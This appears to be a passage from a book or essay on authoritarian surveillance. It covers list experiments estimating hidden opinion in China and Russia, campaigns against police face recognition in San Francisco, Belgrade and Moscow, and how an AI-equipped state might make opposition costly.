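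A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without telling the interviewer what it is. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person reports only how many are true. The average answer is 1.5. The second group sees the same statements plus "I support the government", and its average is 2.1.

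Since the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.6 must come from the added statement, so about 60 per cent of people support the government. A woman who answers "two" does not reveal her own view. If 93 per cent of people said they supported the government when an interviewer asked them directly, about 33 per cent would be hiding their real opinion.

In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published list experiments of this kind from China. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 per cent. The results also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 per cent of people from joining protests against the government. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg had earlier found gaps of about 25 percentage points on four questions about support for the government.

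These estimates are much less precise than ordinary survey results, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the example with 2,000 people. People may also count less carefully when a list is longer. When Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their list experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia between 2020 and 2022, his support seemed 10 to 20 points lower than in ordinary polls. But they also found that the method gave underestimates on subjects people had no reason to lie about, so part of the gap was probably an error.

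The same problem could make support look too low in the Chinese results, but some frightened people may lie even in a list experiment, which would make it look too high. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that nine in ten Chinese people certainly support their government, but too weak to show that most secretly oppose it. People who don't support a government may be indifferent rather than hostile.

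A ruler could use list experiments himself to find out how many people oppose him without making anyone admit it. But the method works only while people believe nobody can trace their answers. If AI surveillance convinced them that the government could read everything they typed, they would have no reason to trust the list to hide their views, and the ruler would lose one of his few ways to get honest answers.

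### When opposition has limited face recognition

People in democracies can criticise surveillance more safely, but many support it. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in November 2021, 46 per cent thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. A 2019 survey by Kostka and two colleagues found that people in China accepted face recognition most readily and Germans least, with the British and Americans in between.

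Opponents have still won legal limits. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, and the city's supervisors passed it eight to one. The police had tested the technology but were not using it at the time, so they had little to give up. Boston, Portland and other cities soon followed.

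The bans have been hard to enforce. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run face searches for them at least five times. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 as violent crime rose. In 2025 the newspaper revealed that officers there had been receiving live alerts for two years from a private network of face-recognition cameras.

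Campaigners in Serbia succeeded under a less democratic government. In 2019 the authorities announced that they would install Chinese face-recognition cameras across Belgrade. Campaigners asked residents to photograph and map the cameras, and argued that the police had no legal right to use face recognition. The government drafted a law to permit it, but withdrew the draft in 2021 after public objections. It withdrew a second draft in 2022, though the cameras stayed up.

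Similar tactics failed in Moscow. The activist Alyona Popova sued the authorities, arguing that they had illegally used face recognition on her after she protested alone outside parliament in 2018. A court rejected her case in November 2019. In February 2020, police detained her and several others who had painted their faces to protest the cameras. Another court dismissed her second lawsuit a month later, and the city later extended face recognition across its metro.

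Californian campaigners could lobby elected officials without risking arrest, and Serbian campaigners could still embarrass their government, but the courts and city government in Moscow had little reason to respond to objections. Nothing suggests that people in San Francisco resented face recognition more than Popova and her supporters did.

### What an AI-equipped state could take away

Opposition can restrain a controller only if people notice the control. A state could slant its chatbots' answers only slightly and ban the kind of software that Smith and colleagues built to expose manipulation. Surveillance is harder to conceal if its purpose is to frighten people, because a camera deters only those who know about it. A ruler could hide the cameras to catch more people, but then fewer would be afraid to break the rules.

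People also need alternatives to a chatbot they distrust. Someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot can close it and read a newspaper, but they can't avoid a state's chatbot if the state has blocked the alternatives and made the chatbot the only way to book a doctor's appointment or claim a pension.

In *Authoritarian surveillance and public support for digital governance solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) argue that even entrenched autocracies need popular support to make digital government work. People who resent an app can ignore it or enter false information. Doing either would be much harder if they needed the app to buy food and the state could check their answers against other records.

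AI might help a state most by making opposition dangerous. The residents who mapped Belgrade's cameras could do so fairly safely. If software identified everyone who took part in such a campaign and automatically stopped them from buying train tickets, few people might join the next one. Officials in Henan used health codes against bank depositors in much the same way. Such penalties would work best against small groups, because if a tenth of the workforce couldn't board a train, factories and hospitals would run short of staff, and loyal citizens would suffer too.

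The officials who ran such a system would also live under it. If party members already like surveillance less than other people do, some of them might quietly remove a friend's name from a blacklist or ignore an alert. Automation could take away those opportunities, but until it did, some of the people best placed to weaken the system would resent it.
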